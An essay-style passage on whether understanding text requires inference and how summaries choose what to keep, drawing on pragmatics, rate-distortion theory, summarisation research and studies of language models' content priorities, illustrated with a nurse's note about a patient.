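Carston has tried to find cases where association would give the wrong answer. Mazzarella's *Accessibility and Relevance* examines one in which a student, Sarah, tells her lecturer, Robyn, that "Neil has broken his leg". Robyn has a young son called Neil, who is always getting into trouble and is constantly on her mind. She also has a colleague called Neil, who teaches Sarah. If hearers take a name to refer to the most active candidate, Robyn should think of her son. She thinks of the colleague instead, because Sarah doesn't know the son exists.

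Recanati replies that Robyn may fit the sentence into a further schema, "the speaker says that …", in which Sarah and the son don't go together. Mazzarella asks what would trigger this schema. If it is always active, hearers always take account of the speaker, and Recanati loses the contrast between primary and secondary processes. If it becomes active only when Robyn notices that Sarah couldn't mean her son, she has already made the inference. Mazzone's simpler answer is that talking to Sarah brings the university to mind, and with it the colleague. Mazzarella finds this more convincing, but doubts that the extra activation would always outweigh a mother's worry.

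Mazzarella then changes the example so that the university context suggests the wrong man. Two students, Peter and Mary, are discussing their courses, and Mary says, "I have to see Neil on Wednesday." Their syntax lecturer and a man they met at a party are both called Neil. The rest of the conversation points to the lecturer, but Peter knows that Mary would never use a lecturer's first name, so he takes her to mean the man from the party. This case is harder to explain by association, though perhaps not decisive. Peter has heard Mary talk about lecturers many times, and those memories could themselves link "Neil", when she says it, with someone her own age.

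Carston also objects to the idea that communication requires inference only in special cases. The exchange about petrol is ordinary, and would sound stranger if the passer-by spelled out that the garage was open and sold petrol. Sometimes a listener needs an implied assumption to complete the explicit content. In "The picnic was awful. The beer was warm", the listener has to assume that the beer was part of the picnic to know which beer the speaker means. This is good evidence against the view that explicit content always comes first, but weaker evidence that the listener is inferring rather than associating, since anyone's schema for a picnic is likely to include drinks.

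### The lifebuoy and the basketball

Rubio-Fernández (2013), in *Associative and inferential processes in pragmatic enrichment*, tried to settle the question by timing readers. The participants read short stories on a screen, one segment at a time, and pressed a button when they were ready for the next. In one story, John spends his afternoons at a swimming pool reading the papers. He can't swim. When he falls in, his best friend throws him an object and then waits at the side. Different participants saw different objects:

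| Object | Does the story bring it to mind? | Would it help John? |
|---|---|---|
| Lifebuoy | Yes, through the drowning | Yes |
| Newspaper | Yes, through his reading | No |
| Basketball | No | Yes |

The theories make different predictions about the basketball. People think of basketballs as round whenever they read the word, but they think of them as floating only when the situation calls for it. Following the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, Rubio-Fernández assumed that readers have to infer that a basketball floats. If Recanati was right, readers should not anticipate "a basketball", because no ordinary schema of drowning includes one. They should then slow down over the following words as they switch from association to inference. If relevance theory was right, readers would already expect the friend to throw something helpful, so they should read "a basketball" quickly and not slow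 down afterward.

Mazzarella, in *Associative and inferential approaches to pragmatics*, explains how Rubio-Fernández measured this. The object phrases differ in length and familiarity, so Rubio-Fernández compared the reading time for each with the time for the same phrase in a neutral story. The time for the next segment, "and then just waited", would show any later difficulty. Readers were faster on "a basketball" than in the neutral story, and about as fast as on the two objects that the story brings to mind. They didn't slow down on the next segment. Rubio-Fernández concluded that inference is part of normal reading from an early stage, and works on single words as well as whole utterances.

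Mazzarella accepts that inference starts early but not that the experiment shows inference contributing to explicit content. Readers of the swimming-pool story infer that the friend threw the ball to save John. The sentence "his best friend threw him a basketball" would still be true if the friend had thrown it to tease him, so the intention to save John seems to be an implicature rather than part of the explicit content. Recanati has always held that implicatures come from inference, and he also allows inference to run alongside association from early on, so he would expect the same reading times.

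Rubio-Fernández had also run a preliminary test, in which participants answered the question "Can a basketball be used to stay afloat?" faster after the pool story than after a story about spending birthday money. Rubio-Fernández ruled out an automatic chain of associations from basketball to air to floating, because it should have worked equally well after both stories. But Mazzarella points out that a drowning schema would be active only after the pool story, and could produce the same difference without any inference.

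Some of the other stories may be a fairer test. In one, Lucy works bread dough with a rolling pin, an empty bottle or an empty stool. The reader has to adjust "working" to mean something like rolling out, and that meaning does seem to be part of what the sentence says. Mazzarella suggests analysing these stories separately, though the objection about schemas would still apply to them. An earlier experiment by Rubio-Fernández on metaphor had a similar problem. 400 milliseconds after hearing that a boy was "a cheetah", people still had both the relevant idea of speed and the irrelevant idea of a cat active, and no difference between them appeared until 1,000 milliseconds. This could mean that relevance selects the meaning, or just that association takes more than 400 milliseconds to settle.

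Mazzarella suspects that no experiment will separate a sophisticated enough associative system from a fast, automatic inferential one. Mazzone (2016), in *What kind of associative and inferential processes?*, says one reason for the confusion is that "associative" can describe either how a process behaves or how the brain carries it out. A process could be carried out through associations and still behave like inference, so finding that a human reader or a machine uses associations doesn't rule out inference.

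### A content that needs little context

Emma Borg, and separately Herman Cappelen and Ernest Lepore, defend minimalism, the view that a sentence has a content of its own that needs very little context. In Borg's version, the hearer chooses between senses of ambiguous words and assigns referents to expressions such as "I" and "she", and the words and grammar supply the rest. A natural way to apply this to "It is raining" is to count the sentence as true if it is raining anywhere. Borg accepts that such contents are often extremely general.

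In an earlier book, Borg assigned the two kinds of understanding to different parts of the mind. A self-contained language faculty computes the literal content, while open-ended reasoning, which can draw on anything the person knows, works out what the speaker meant. A reader with only the language faculty would be close to the hoped-for machine, since it would decode the sentence without working out what the speaker meant.

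Could it write a summary? If it also declined to guess at referents, this is roughly what it would get from the nurse's note:

> "Mrs Okafor, not for the first time, did not take some tablets of hers. Her daughter rang somebody. A female person said that a female person can't manage some stairs. The speaker has asked for a visit on a Tuesday."

This summary is safe but nearly useless to a colleague. It doesn't establish that the visit is to Mrs Okafor, because the nurse left that to context. If the program assigns a referent to "she", the summary is more useful, but the program has to choose between the mother and the daughter, and grammar doesn't determine which is meant. Minimal content may help check that a summary keeps what the words definitely express, but it is too thin to write a useful summary from.

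Leaving context out can also mislead. If a colleague in Leeds writes "It is raining" and a program copies the sentence into a summary for someone in Cardiff, that reader may well take it to be about Cardiff. The reader would then have a false belief, even though the copy has the same minimal content as the original. A summariser could prevent this by adding "in Leeds", but it would have to get that detail from outside the sentence.

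People sometimes want only minimal content. Borg mentions certain legal exchanges, in which speakers may assert only the literal meaning of their sentences. But Recanati and others doubt that hearers normally form minimal contents at all. If hearers don't, a reader that stops at minimal content is doing something different from what people do, rather than the first half of it.

### Inference as the test of understanding

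The American philosopher Robert Brandom would object to the search for understanding without inference. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he argues that to understand a claim is to know its place in a network of inferences, including what would justify making it, what else it commits the speaker to, and what it rules out. He contrasts a person with a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" at red things. The parrot may sort colours as reliably as the person does, but it doesn't know that a red thing is coloured or that it isn't green, so it hasn't said anything about colour.

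By this standard, a reader who understands "Mrs Okafor didn't take her tablets" must know that it rules out her having taken them all but doesn't justify concluding that she refused. A program that could reproduce the sentence without knowing what follows from it would be like the parrot. The entry "non-compliant" would then be a failure of understanding as well as restraint, because its writer got wrong what the nurse's words committed her to.

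Brandom calls a report non-inferential when the speaker doesn't infer it from anything, as when a person sees a red wall and says "That's red." It still counts as a report because the person could use it in inferences. So on Brandom's theory, a reader can understand a particular sentence without inferring anything from it, but only if the reader is able to make inferences. This gives little support to the hope that a text-processing system is safe because it can't make inferences.

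The usual objection, which Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore pressed for many years, is that people draw different inferences from the same sentence. A pharmacist concludes much more from "didn't take her tablets" than a neighbour does. If all those inferences make up the meaning, the two don't mean the same thing by the sentence, and it is hard to see how either could report what the other said. Brandom replies that communication doesn't need identical meanings. Each person only needs to keep track of what the other is committed to, as players in a game keep score for both sides. Keeping track of this still takes a lot of inference, including inference about other people.

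### Accepting what somebody says

A colleague who has understood the nurse normally believes her, too. In "Content Preservation" (1993), Tyler Burge argued that this needn't take a further inference from "the nurse said so" and "nurses are usually right" to the conclusion that what she said is true. He compares learning from other people to remembering a line from earlier in a proof. Memory makes the line available again, but the fact that one remembers it is not a further premise of the proof. Malmgren, in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, quotes Burge's definition of such a "purely preservative" process, which "introduces no subject matter", adds no support of its own, and only preserves a content with whatever support it already had.

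Burge's claim is about what makes a belief reasonable, and it doesn't settle what happens in the hearer's mind. *A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013) identifies two default entitlements at the centre of the argument, which allow hearers to rely on their own understanding and on the rationality of the source. Hearers need no argument for either, although evidence can overturn both. If the colleague knows that the nurse often mixes up her patients, the default no longer holds.

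Recanati quotes Burge in support of the view that understanding is direct, but someone can use inference to understand a statement and still accept it without argument. A colleague might use a great deal of automatic inference to work out who "she" is, then accept the result without any argument about the nurse's honesty. A process also has to get the content right in order to preserve it. If the daughter said that she herself can't manage the stairs, a record that lists Mrs Okafor as having poor mobility makes a claim about a different person, and the entitlement to trust the daughter doesn't extend to that claim. A reply to Burge in the *Philosophical Review*, *Is verbal communication a purely preservative process?* (1998), criticises the idea that ordinary communication works as memory does in a proof.

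Ruth Millikan makes a stronger claim than Burge, and experiments can test it. Mazzarella and Vaccargiu (2024), in *Communication*, contrast it with the inferential view. Millikan thinks that someone who hears "Johnny is in the garden" normally forms a belief about Johnny as directly as someone who sees him there. The hearer comes to believe that Johnny is in the garden, not that the speaker means he is. Relevance theorists think comprehension produces a thought about the speaker, which the hearer then accepts or rejects. If Millikan is right, even a human reader can easily lose "she said", because understanding a sentence normally produces a belief that leaves the speaker out.

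Some evidence suggests that people automatically believe what they read. In 1990 Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed people made-up facts about words in the Hopi language, each labelled true or false. People given another task when the label appeared tended to remember false statements as true, but not the reverse. But Uri Hasson and colleagues found in 2005 that the effect disappeared when it was informative to learn that a statement was false, as with "George has a television". In another study, Dutch readers saw sentences that described their trains, which are yellow, as white or sour. Their brains responded similarly to the false sentence and the nonsensical one, so the readers were checking what they read against what they knew while still making sense of it.

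Even infants become less likely to trust someone who is repeatedly wrong. In one experiment, an adult kept pointing to the wrong container while children of 12 to 15 months looked for a toy. When the adult didn't know where the toy was, the share of children who followed the pointing fell from 87% to 33% over four trials. When she was deceiving them, it fell from 90% to 38%. Mazzarella and Vaccargiu think findings like these favour the inferential view, but grant that they are far from conclusive. A defender of Millikan can still say that belief is the default and that repeated errors trigger a filter.

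### Which readers could do without inference

Each of these views has a different answer for someone who wants a reader that makes no inferences.

| View | The least inferential reader it allows | What that reader still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Grice | One that stops at what is said and draws no implicatures | Choose senses and referents |
| Sperber and Wilson | None, since explicit content also takes inference | Infer automatically, usually without deliberation |
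| Recanati | One that relies on association unless the result is odd | Supply places and people that the words leave open |
| Borg, Cappelen and Lepore | One that decodes the sentence and stops | Choose senses and referents, and put up with very general contents |
| Brandom | One that makes no inference on this occasion | Be able to make inferences with the content |
| Burge | One that accepts what it understands without arguing for it | Understand it correctly first |

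If inference means any step to something the input doesn't state, Recanati's reader makes inferences all the time. It goes from "It is raining" to "It is raining in London", and the addition can be false however directly it came to mind. Recanati doesn't call this inference because he reserves the word for moves from premises to a conclusion they support. That usage is reasonable, but it gives no assurance about what ends up in a patient's record. The minimalist's reader comes closest to adding nothing, but only with sentences that have no ambiguous words and no pronouns whose reference it has to guess.

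The case that understanding takes no inference is stronger if "inference" means only deliberate reasoning. Sperber and Wilson think ordinary comprehension is automatic, and Recanati agrees about explicit content, so a reader could take in most of the nurse's note without deliberating. Brandom's view is still a problem for this case, because it holds that a reader that understands must at least be able to work out what follows from what it reads.

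A program needs to know something about mothers, daughters and stairs even to leave the pronoun unresolved, as in "Daughter rang: says she (unclear who) can't manage the stairs". It has to recognise that "she" could mean either woman before it can mark the pronoun as unclear.

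## Choosing what to keep

Suppose the nurse has cleared up the pronoun, and Mrs Okafor is the one who can't manage the stairs. A program that shortens the note still needs a standard for what to drop, because a shorter version that a colleague can read nearly always contains less. A zip program can shorten a text without losing anything by replacing repeated strings with short codes, but nobody can read the compressed file.

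### One note, two readers

The note contains four statements: Mrs Okafor didn't take her tablets, her daughter rang, Mrs Okafor can't manage the stairs, and the nurse has asked for a visit on Tuesday. Suppose the record has room for two. A pharmacist and a physiotherapist each weight every statement by how much losing it would matter to them. The weights are invented.

| Statement | Pharmacist | Physiotherapist |
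|---|---|---|
| Tablets | 5 | 1 |
| Call | 1 | 1 |
| Stairs | 1 | 5 |
| Visit | 2 | 3 |

A reader's loss is the total weight of the statements the summary leaves out. There are six ways to keep two of four statements.

| Statements kept | Pharmacist's loss | Physiotherapist's loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tablets, call | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Tablets, stairs | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Tablets, visit | 2 | 6 | 8 |
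| Call, stairs | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Call, visit | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Stairs, visit | 6 | 2 | 8 |

The best summary for the pharmacist keeps the tablets and the visit, with a loss of 2 for her but 6 for the physiotherapist. The best summary for the physiotherapist keeps the stairs and the visit, with a loss of 2 for him but 6 for the pharmacist. Both summaries are the same length and add nothing to the note, so testing for faithfulness can't show which one to use.

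A clinic that wants one summary for both readers might add up their losses. The summary that keeps the tablets and the stairs has the lowest total, 7, but it drops the visit, which each reader would have kept. Adding the losses also counts the two readers equally, which might not suit a clinic where the pharmacist reads every record and the physiotherapist reads one in ten.

### The fewest bits for a given loss

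Rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with compression that loses something, makes this trade-off exact. It starts from a distortion measure, a rule that says how bad it is to replace one message with another. Cover and Thomas (1991), in *Elements of Information Theory*, define the rate-distortion function, which gives the smallest number of bits per message that can keep the average distortion down to a chosen level:

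R(D) = min I(X; X̂), over all p(x̂ | x) for which Σ p(x) p(x̂ | x) d(x, x̂) ≤ D

- X is the original message, which varies from case to case, and p(x) is the probability that it is the particular message x.
- X̂ is the version that reaches the reader, and x̂ is a particular version.
- p(x̂ | x) is the compression rule. It gives the probability that the program turns x into x̂.
- d(x, x̂) is the distortion measure, the cost of giving the reader x̂ when the original was x.
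- Σ adds up that cost over every pair of x and x̂, weighted by how often the pair occurs. The result is the average distortion, and D is the most that the user will accept.
- I(X; X̂) is the mutual information, the average number of bits that X̂ gives about X. It equals Σ p(x, x̂) log₂ [p(x̂ | x) / p(x̂)], where p(x, x̂) is the probability of the pair and p(x̂) is the overall probability of x̂. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.
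- "min" means taking the smallest value of I(X; X̂) that any permitted rule achieves.

Suppose a clinic records whether each of its many patients took their tablets, and half of them did. A record without errors takes one bit per patient. If each wrong entry counts as a distortion of 1, Cover and Thomas's result gives R(D) = 1 − H(D) bits per patient, where D is the fraction of wrong entries and H(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂ (1 − D). When D is 0.11, H(D) is about 0.5, so a clinic that accepts 11% wrong entries can cut its record to about half the size.

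Now suppose the clinic only worries about overlooking a patient who skipped a dose. The distortion is 1 when "skipped" becomes "taken" and 0 in every other case. A program can then write "skipped" for every patient with zero average distortion. The record needs no bits, because it is the same whatever the patients did. The least information needed for zero distortion has fallen from one bit per patient to none, even though the patients haven't changed. R(D) is undefined until somebody chooses d, because the average distortion that D limits is calculated from d.

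The mathematics doesn't determine which d to choose. Engineers often use the squared difference between two signals because it is simple, but Cover and Thomas point out that it can be a poor match for human hearing. Shifting a speech recording slightly in time produces a large squared difference, although the two versions sound almost the same.

Text has the same problem. In *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization*, Arda and Yener (2025) adapt the theory to summaries, where the wording matters as well as the number of bits because a person reads the compressed version directly. They start with a small example of four equally likely texts, each four digits long. The lowest average distortion is 0.75 when a summary can have at most one digit, 0.25 with at most two, and zero with at most three. These values follow from a table of distortions that Arda and Yener made up for the example.

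For real news articles, Arda and Yener had to find a measure of distortion, and they note that the best one is still an open research question. They used a language model to turn each article and each summary into a long list of numbers, and took the squared distance between the lists as the distortion. Two summarisers trained on the same collection of news did better by this measure than one trained on a different collection. Arda and Yener take this as confirmation that the measure is reliable, but it is thin support. No single distance can be right for both the pharmacist and the physiotherapist, because they rank the same summaries in different orders.

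*Document Understanding, Measurement, and Manipulation Using Category Theory* (2025) proposes a measure that is easier to interpret, the percentage of questions that a summary leaves unanswered. That percentage depends on who writes the questions.

### Letting the reader's task set the measure

In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) write that extracting a relevant summary is "not well posed without a suitable definition of relevance", and that choosing a distortion measure arbitrarily means choosing arbitrarily which features matter. They propose naming a second variable, Y, and keeping whatever information the message carries about it. For example, a transcript of a speech recording is an excellent summary if Y is the words, but it loses most of the useful information if Y is the speaker's identity.

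In the notation used above, their method looks for the compression rule p(x̂ | x) that minimises

I(X̂; X) − β I(X̂; Y)

The first term is the number of bits the summary keeps about the original. I(X̂; Y) is the number it keeps about Y, and β sets how much weight each bit about Y gets. If β is zero, every message gets the same summary. As β grows, the summaries become more detailed.

The formula determines the distortion measure, so nobody has to supply one. The distortion from replacing x with x̂ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between p(y | x) and p(y | x̂), which measures how much the replacement changes predictions about Y. Let Y be whether the pharmacist rings the patient. Suppose she rings after 90% of notes that report missed tablets and 10% of notes that report none missed, and that the two kinds of note are equally common. If both kinds get the same summary, a reader can only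 predict a call with a probability of 50%, and the distortion is about 0.53 bits. Two notes that differ only in what they say about the stairs, and after which she is equally likely to ring, can share a summary with no distortion.

The user now chooses Y instead of d. This is an improvement, because it is easier to name a summary's purpose than to rate how much every possible omission matters. But the method also requires data on how messages relate to outcomes, which in practice means records of what readers have done. If the clinic's pharmacists have never rung anyone about stairs, the method will leave out the stairs, even if Mrs Okafor misses her tablets because they are upstairs.

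Peyrard (2018), in *A Simple Theoretical Model of Importance for Summarization*, also takes account of what the reader already knows. Peyrard divides a text into atomic pieces of information, called semantic units. Unit i has a share dᵢ of the source and a share kᵢ of the reader's background knowledge. Importance should rise with dᵢ and fall with kᵢ. Peyrard adds two technical conditions, that the importances sum to one and that amounts of information add up in the usual way, and proves that the formula must then have this form:

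importance of unit i = (1/C) × dᵢ^α / kᵢ^β

C makes the importances sum to one. The exponents α and β set how much emphasis goes on the source and on novelty. This β is different from the one in the bottleneck formula. The best summary follows these importances as closely as possible without repeating itself.

Suppose each of the four statements in the nurse's note makes up a quarter of the source, and both exponents are 1. Suppose also that the reader is a colleague who visited last week and already knows about the stairs, so kᵢ is 0.7 for the stairs and 0.1 for each of the others. The stairs then get an importance of about 0.05, and the other three statements get 0.32 each. Dropping the stairs makes sense for this reader, but the daughter's call ranks as high as the missed tablets because both are equally new to her. To favour the tablets, somebody has to specify that she cares about them.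 Peyrard allows for this by giving a low kᵢ to whatever interests the reader, as if she didn't know it yet, which is another way of applying the pharmacist's weights.

Peyrard tested a simple version, with words as the units and both exponents set to 1, on summaries from two competitions with more than 50 systems in each. On ordinary summaries, its ranking agreed with human scores better than any rival method's, with a Kendall's tau of 0.294 against 0.225 for the best rival. Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.294 means the rankings agree on about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Novelty alone reached 0.091. Peyrard calls the reader's knowledge a free parameter, and suggests tuning it and the exponents to fit human judgements.

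### When copied sentences lose their neighbours

The weights in the nurse's example are based on the assumption that a statement is worth the same whatever else the summary contains. Cover and Thomas make a similar assumption when they define the distortion of a sequence as the average over its symbols, though they remark that other definitions would be reasonable. For sentences, the assumption often fails. The physiotherapist's best pair, copied word for word from the dictation, is "She said she can't manage the stairs. I've asked for a visit on Tuesday." The call had a weight of only 1, but a summary that mentions neither the call nor the tablets doesn't identify anyone.

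Zhang and colleagues found at least one problem in 30.3% of summaries made of text copied from news articles. They sorted the problems into five types, and some summaries had several.

| Problem | What goes wrong | Share of summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | A pronoun or similar expression refers to something different from what it referred to in the source | 3.9% |
| Incomplete coreference | A pronoun or similar expression refers to nothing, or could refer to several things | 15.4% |
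| Incorrect discourse | A linking word such as "but", or part of a sentence, connects to the wrong neighbour | 1.1% |
| Incomplete discourse | A linking word or part of a sentence lacks the neighbour it needs | 10.7% |
| Other misleading information | The selection gives a wrong impression in some other way, for example by changing the mood | 4.9% |

One of the articles reported that most people who try to climb Mount Everest fail, but that they leave behind thousands of pounds of rubbish. "That's why", it continued, a team from the Indian army planned to go up and collect some. One system copied the sentence about the failed climbers and the sentence beginning "That's why", but left out the mention of rubbish between them, so the failures appear to be the reason for the clean-up. Another system, which copied parts of sentences, put "More than 200 climbers have died" just before "to clean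 up the trash", although those climbers died trying to climb the mountain.

People don't always agree about what is misleading. The two checkers agreed on only 79 of the 149 summaries that at least one of them put in the last category, and Zhang and colleagues counted only those 79.

The two systems with the most problems had the unfair advantage of access to a human-written summary of each article. They copied the passages that overlapped with it most, so their selections came closest to what a person had thought worth keeping. But these passages often came from the middle of the article and depended on the sentences around them. Choosing important content can conflict with keeping it intelligible, at least for a system that may only copy.

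Copying the first three sentences did best because, as Zhang and colleagues explain, the start of an article usually makes sense without the rest. This explains the lack of stray pronouns but not why the summary is useful, because the checkers were looking for misleading content, not missing content. The rule interprets nothing and would copy the first three sentences of a recipe in the same way. The summary is useful because journalists have already interpreted the events and ranked them.

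The nurse dictated her note in a different order. If the summary has room for two sentences, the rule keeps the ones about the tablets and the call. The pharmacist loses 3 and the physiotherapist loses 8, the largest loss in the table.

Software can repair some copied summaries by replacing a pronoun with the name or phrase it stood for. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 28 incorrect references and fixed 16. But the program first had to identify what each expression referred to in the article, which is the kind of interpretation copying was supposed to avoid.

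### What a summary is for

Sparck Jones thought that purpose mattered more than anything else about a summary, and that people who built summarisers often failed to state it. She divided purpose into situation, audience and use. The situation covers whether anyone knows in advance who will use the summary, when and for what. The audience is the kind of reader, including how much they already know. The use may be to find the source again, preview it, replace it, refresh a reader's memory of it, or prompt someone to read it. "Okafor: tablets, stairs, visit" would be a good preview for a colleague who is about to read the nurse's note, but a bad replacement for the note.

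She called the general-purpose summary an ignis fatuus, or will-o'-the-wisp. Even a writer who only wants a summary to reflect its source tacitly assumes that the summary's readers know about as much as the source's intended readers did.

Sparck Jones argued that fairly shallow methods could succeed because authors emphasise and repeat what matters to them, so a program that understands the text imperfectly should still pick it up. This is plausible for a long article, but much less so for a four-sentence note that mentions everything once. Repetition is also evidence of what mattered to the writer, which may not be what the reader needs.

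Her view of purpose also affects how to test a summary. She imagined a service that sends librarians summaries of book reviews to help them decide what to buy. A proper test would check whether librarians make the same decisions from the summaries as from the full reviews. In the clinic, the test would check whether the pharmacist does the same thing after reading the summary as she would after reading the note. This resembles the information bottleneck with the pharmacist's decision as Y, and it would need different summaries for the physiotherapist. Such tests are expensive, and researchers have mostly not used them. *Summarization with Graphical Elements* (2022) notes that work on summarising still often overlooks purpose.

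### What language models keep

People often ask a language model to "summarise this" without mentioning a reader or a purpose. The model still selects what to include, and researchers have begun to measure which content it tends to select.

*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to test what any model prioritizes when it summarizes. The researchers asked 13 models to summarize the same documents in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, assuming that whatever remains in the shortest version has the highest priority. The documents were abstracts of clinical trials, sections of papers on computational linguistics and astrophysics, and transcripts of meetings. For each kind of document, the researchers wrote questions a reader might ask, such as which treatment a trial tested, and measured how much of the answer each summary contained.

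The models consistently kept some kinds of information before others. For the clinical trials, the focus of the study and the condition being treated appeared even in 10-word summaries, while the study design and the statistical significance of the results mostly appeared at 100 words or more. Each model ranked the questions almost identically from one run to the next, with an average correlation of about 0.98.

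These priorities were only weakly related to those of 18 experts, who rated how important each question was. The correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.35 for the best model's summaries, 0.25 for GPT-4o's, and 0.22 for a baseline that picked its content at random. For example, all three physicians rated the significant statistical results 5 out of 5, compared with 2.5 in the models' summaries. In astrophysics, the broader context of a study ranked high in the summaries, but some experts thought it unnecessary because a specialist would fill it in.

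Part of the mismatch comes from disagreement among the experts. The correlation between their ratings was 0.60 for meetings but only 0.16 for astrophysics. They were also rating questions, and might have chosen differently if they had written summaries. The newest models in the study date from 2024, so later ones may do better.

The researchers also asked the models to rate the questions directly. GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.53 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.25 for its summaries. So such a model may give a sensible answer when a user asks what matters in a trial, then write a summary that follows different priorities.

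More recent models also differ from people, though the gap is sometimes small. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) compared Wikipedia's plot summaries of 150 novels with summaries by nine models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another language model matched each summary sentence to the chapters it described. The Wikipedia summaries left out 22% of chapters. GPT 5.4 left out 17%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 24%, and the other models between 29% and 45%. The models' averages are higher because they include summaries written from only the title and author. With the full text, the models left out 27% on average. Most models also wrote shorter summaries than Wikipedia's editors, which left less room to cover every chapter.

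Nearly all the models gave extra space to the novels' endings, while Wikipedia's summaries covered the novels fairly evenly. Length doesn't explain this emphasis. It was stronger when a model had the full text, and stronger in larger models. The average difference was modest. The typical sentence described a point 57% of the way through the book for GPT 5.4 and 54% for Wikipedia. Endings may well deserve extra space, and Wikipedia's editors are not the final authority on plots. But nobody seems to have chosen this emphasis deliberately, and people who rely on such summaries to learn what happens in the middle of long documents should know about it.

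### Who chose the rule

A program can copy the first three sentences, or every sentence that contains a number, without applying any standard of importance or making any inferences while it runs. Somebody who wants a summariser that makes no judgements could therefore object that a fixed rule avoids the whole difficulty.

But somebody chose that rule over others. An editor who summarizes news articles by their first three sentences relies on knowing how journalists write. If a clinic adopts "copy the first two sentences", the physiotherapist loses 8 on the nurse's note. With "copy the last two sentences", he loses 2 and the pharmacist loses 6. The program can apply either rule without understanding the notes, but choosing well between them requires a person who knows the notes and their readers. Sparck Jones similarly points out that "passive" methods can work without identifying the properties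 of a source but still depend on assumptions about how people will use the summary.

Choosing sentences at random may look more neutral, but it treats all four statements as equally important, and neither reader thinks they are. Averaged over the six possible pairs, the pharmacist would lose 4.5 and the physiotherapist 5, more than twice what each loses with the best summary for that reader.

Another kind of fixed rule specifies in advance which facts to look for, as the clinic's form does. If the form has no field for stairs, no record will mention them. Sparck Jones sums this up as "what you know is what you get". Such a program finds only what its designer expected to matter and misses anything else, even if the source's author thought it vital.

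A fixed rule is still easier to inspect and correct than a language model's priorities. The clinic can write its rule down, and a physiotherapist who notices that summaries keep leaving out stairs can look it up and ask for a change. To discover a model's priorities, he would have to compare many summaries with their sources, because the model's own account of them is unreliable. A program that always copies the first two sentences also can't adjust its selection to influence a particular reader. The drawback is that the clinic has to decide what matters before anyone has seen the note, and the rule applies even when the last sentence is the urgent one. Nurses who know the rule can dictate the most important thing first, which may work very well, but it means the nurses are choosing what to keep.

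## Rewording without adding content

Keeping two of the nurse's four statements shortens her note by about half. A program can shorten it further by rewording those two, but it then needs a way to tell a safe change, such as "visit requested", from one that adds content, such as "visit arranged".

### Three rules for condensing a text

The psychologist Walter Kintsch and the linguist Teun van Dijk proposed rules for condensing as part of a theory of how readers get from a text to its gist. Kintsch and van Dijk (1978), in *Toward a Model of Text Comprehension and Production*, treat a text as a list of propositions, small units of meaning such as "the students complained". Readers condense the list in three ways:

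1. **Deletion:** drop any proposition that readers don't need in order to interpret a later one.
2. **Generalisation:** replace propositions with a more general one, a single step up.
3. **Construction:** replace a group of propositions with one larger fact of which they are normal conditions, parts or consequences.

Even deleting words can require inference. The program may drop "on Tuesday" from the nurse's note because nothing later depends on it. It must keep "Her daughter rang" as long as "She said" follows, because the reader needs to know about the call to tell who spoke. To apply this rule, the program must already have worked out that "she" is the daughter. That takes some knowledge from outside the note, if only that people who ring usually have something to say.

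Generalisation turns "Her daughter rang" into "A relative rang". The program needs the fact that daughters are relatives, which a dictionary could supply, and the new sentence is true whenever the old one is. Generalising a negative sentence can make a true statement false. If "Mrs Okafor didn't take her tablets" becomes "Mrs Okafor didn't take her medicine", the new sentence could be false because she may still have used her eye drops. For the same reason, "can't manage the stairs" does not imply "can't get about".

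Construction could reduce the whole note to "Mrs Okafor isn't coping at home". A busy colleague might find this line the most useful, but it has the least support. Missed tablets and trouble with stairs are normal signs of not coping, but the same note could describe a woman who has a sprained ankle and dislikes one particular pill. Kintsch and van Dijk acknowledge that construction depends on world knowledge. Their example is paying, which is a normal part of both shopping and eating in a restaurant.

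They nevertheless hold that all three rules require the text to entail the gist. By "text" they mean the original plus any missing propositions the reader has already added between its sentences, so much of the inference happens before the rules apply. They also allow that real readers sometimes build a gist from incomplete information.

A reader's goals can also lead them to add content. Kintsch and van Dijk analyze the opening paragraph of a research report from around 1970. In it, Black Panther students tell their college teacher in Los Angeles that police are harassing them and that they are getting many traffic tickets. All of them drive cars with Panther stickers on the bumper. The stated aim of the study is to find out how serious the charges were, and whether they came from "paranoia or reality". In the condensed version, the aim is to find out whether the stickers caused the tickets.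 That is very probably right, but the paragraph doesn't state it. Kintsch and van Dijk assume that readers of research reports, who expect a hypothesis about causes, will infer one if it is missing. Similarly, the clinic's form calls for a reason for the missed tablets, and someone enters "Refused".

The 1978 model took a list of propositions as input rather than English text, and its authors supplied the generalisations by intuition because no theory of inference could provide them. It was therefore not a complete summarising program. It did predict that people who have forgotten the details of a text run the rules backwards. Someone who remembers only that Peter went to Paris by train may add that he went into the station to buy a ticket. This matters for anyone who reads summaries, because a colleague who remembers only that Mrs Okafor isn't coping may supply details that the nurse never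 gave.

### Which rewordings people accept

A summary of the nurse's note is in effect an indirect report ("the nurse said that …"), which need not repeat her words. Philosophers have collected many examples of such reports to see which changes people will accept. Cappelen and Lepore (1997), in *On an Alleged Connection between Indirect Speech and Theory of Meaning*, observe that indirect reports usually summarise. If President Clinton talks at length about his economic programme, a journalist can truthfully report that Clinton says he'll cut taxes, even if he never put it that way.

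The first five cases below come from Wieland's *Indirect Reports and Pragmatics*, and the last comes from Abreu Zavaleta's *Weak Speech Reports*. Wieland borrows the case about not failing any students from Cappelen and Lepore.

| Speaker's words | Report: "A said that …" | Do the words entail it? | Is the report acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I went to the taco stand and bought a soda" | she went to the taco stand | Yes | Yes |
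| "I had some low-fat nachos for lunch" | she had nachos for lunch | Yes | Not if the question is whether she ate anything healthy |
| "I met a woman at the party" | she met a beautiful woman | No | Rarely |
| "I didn't fail any students" | Maryanne passed her exam | Only with further facts | Yes, if Maryanne is one of the students |
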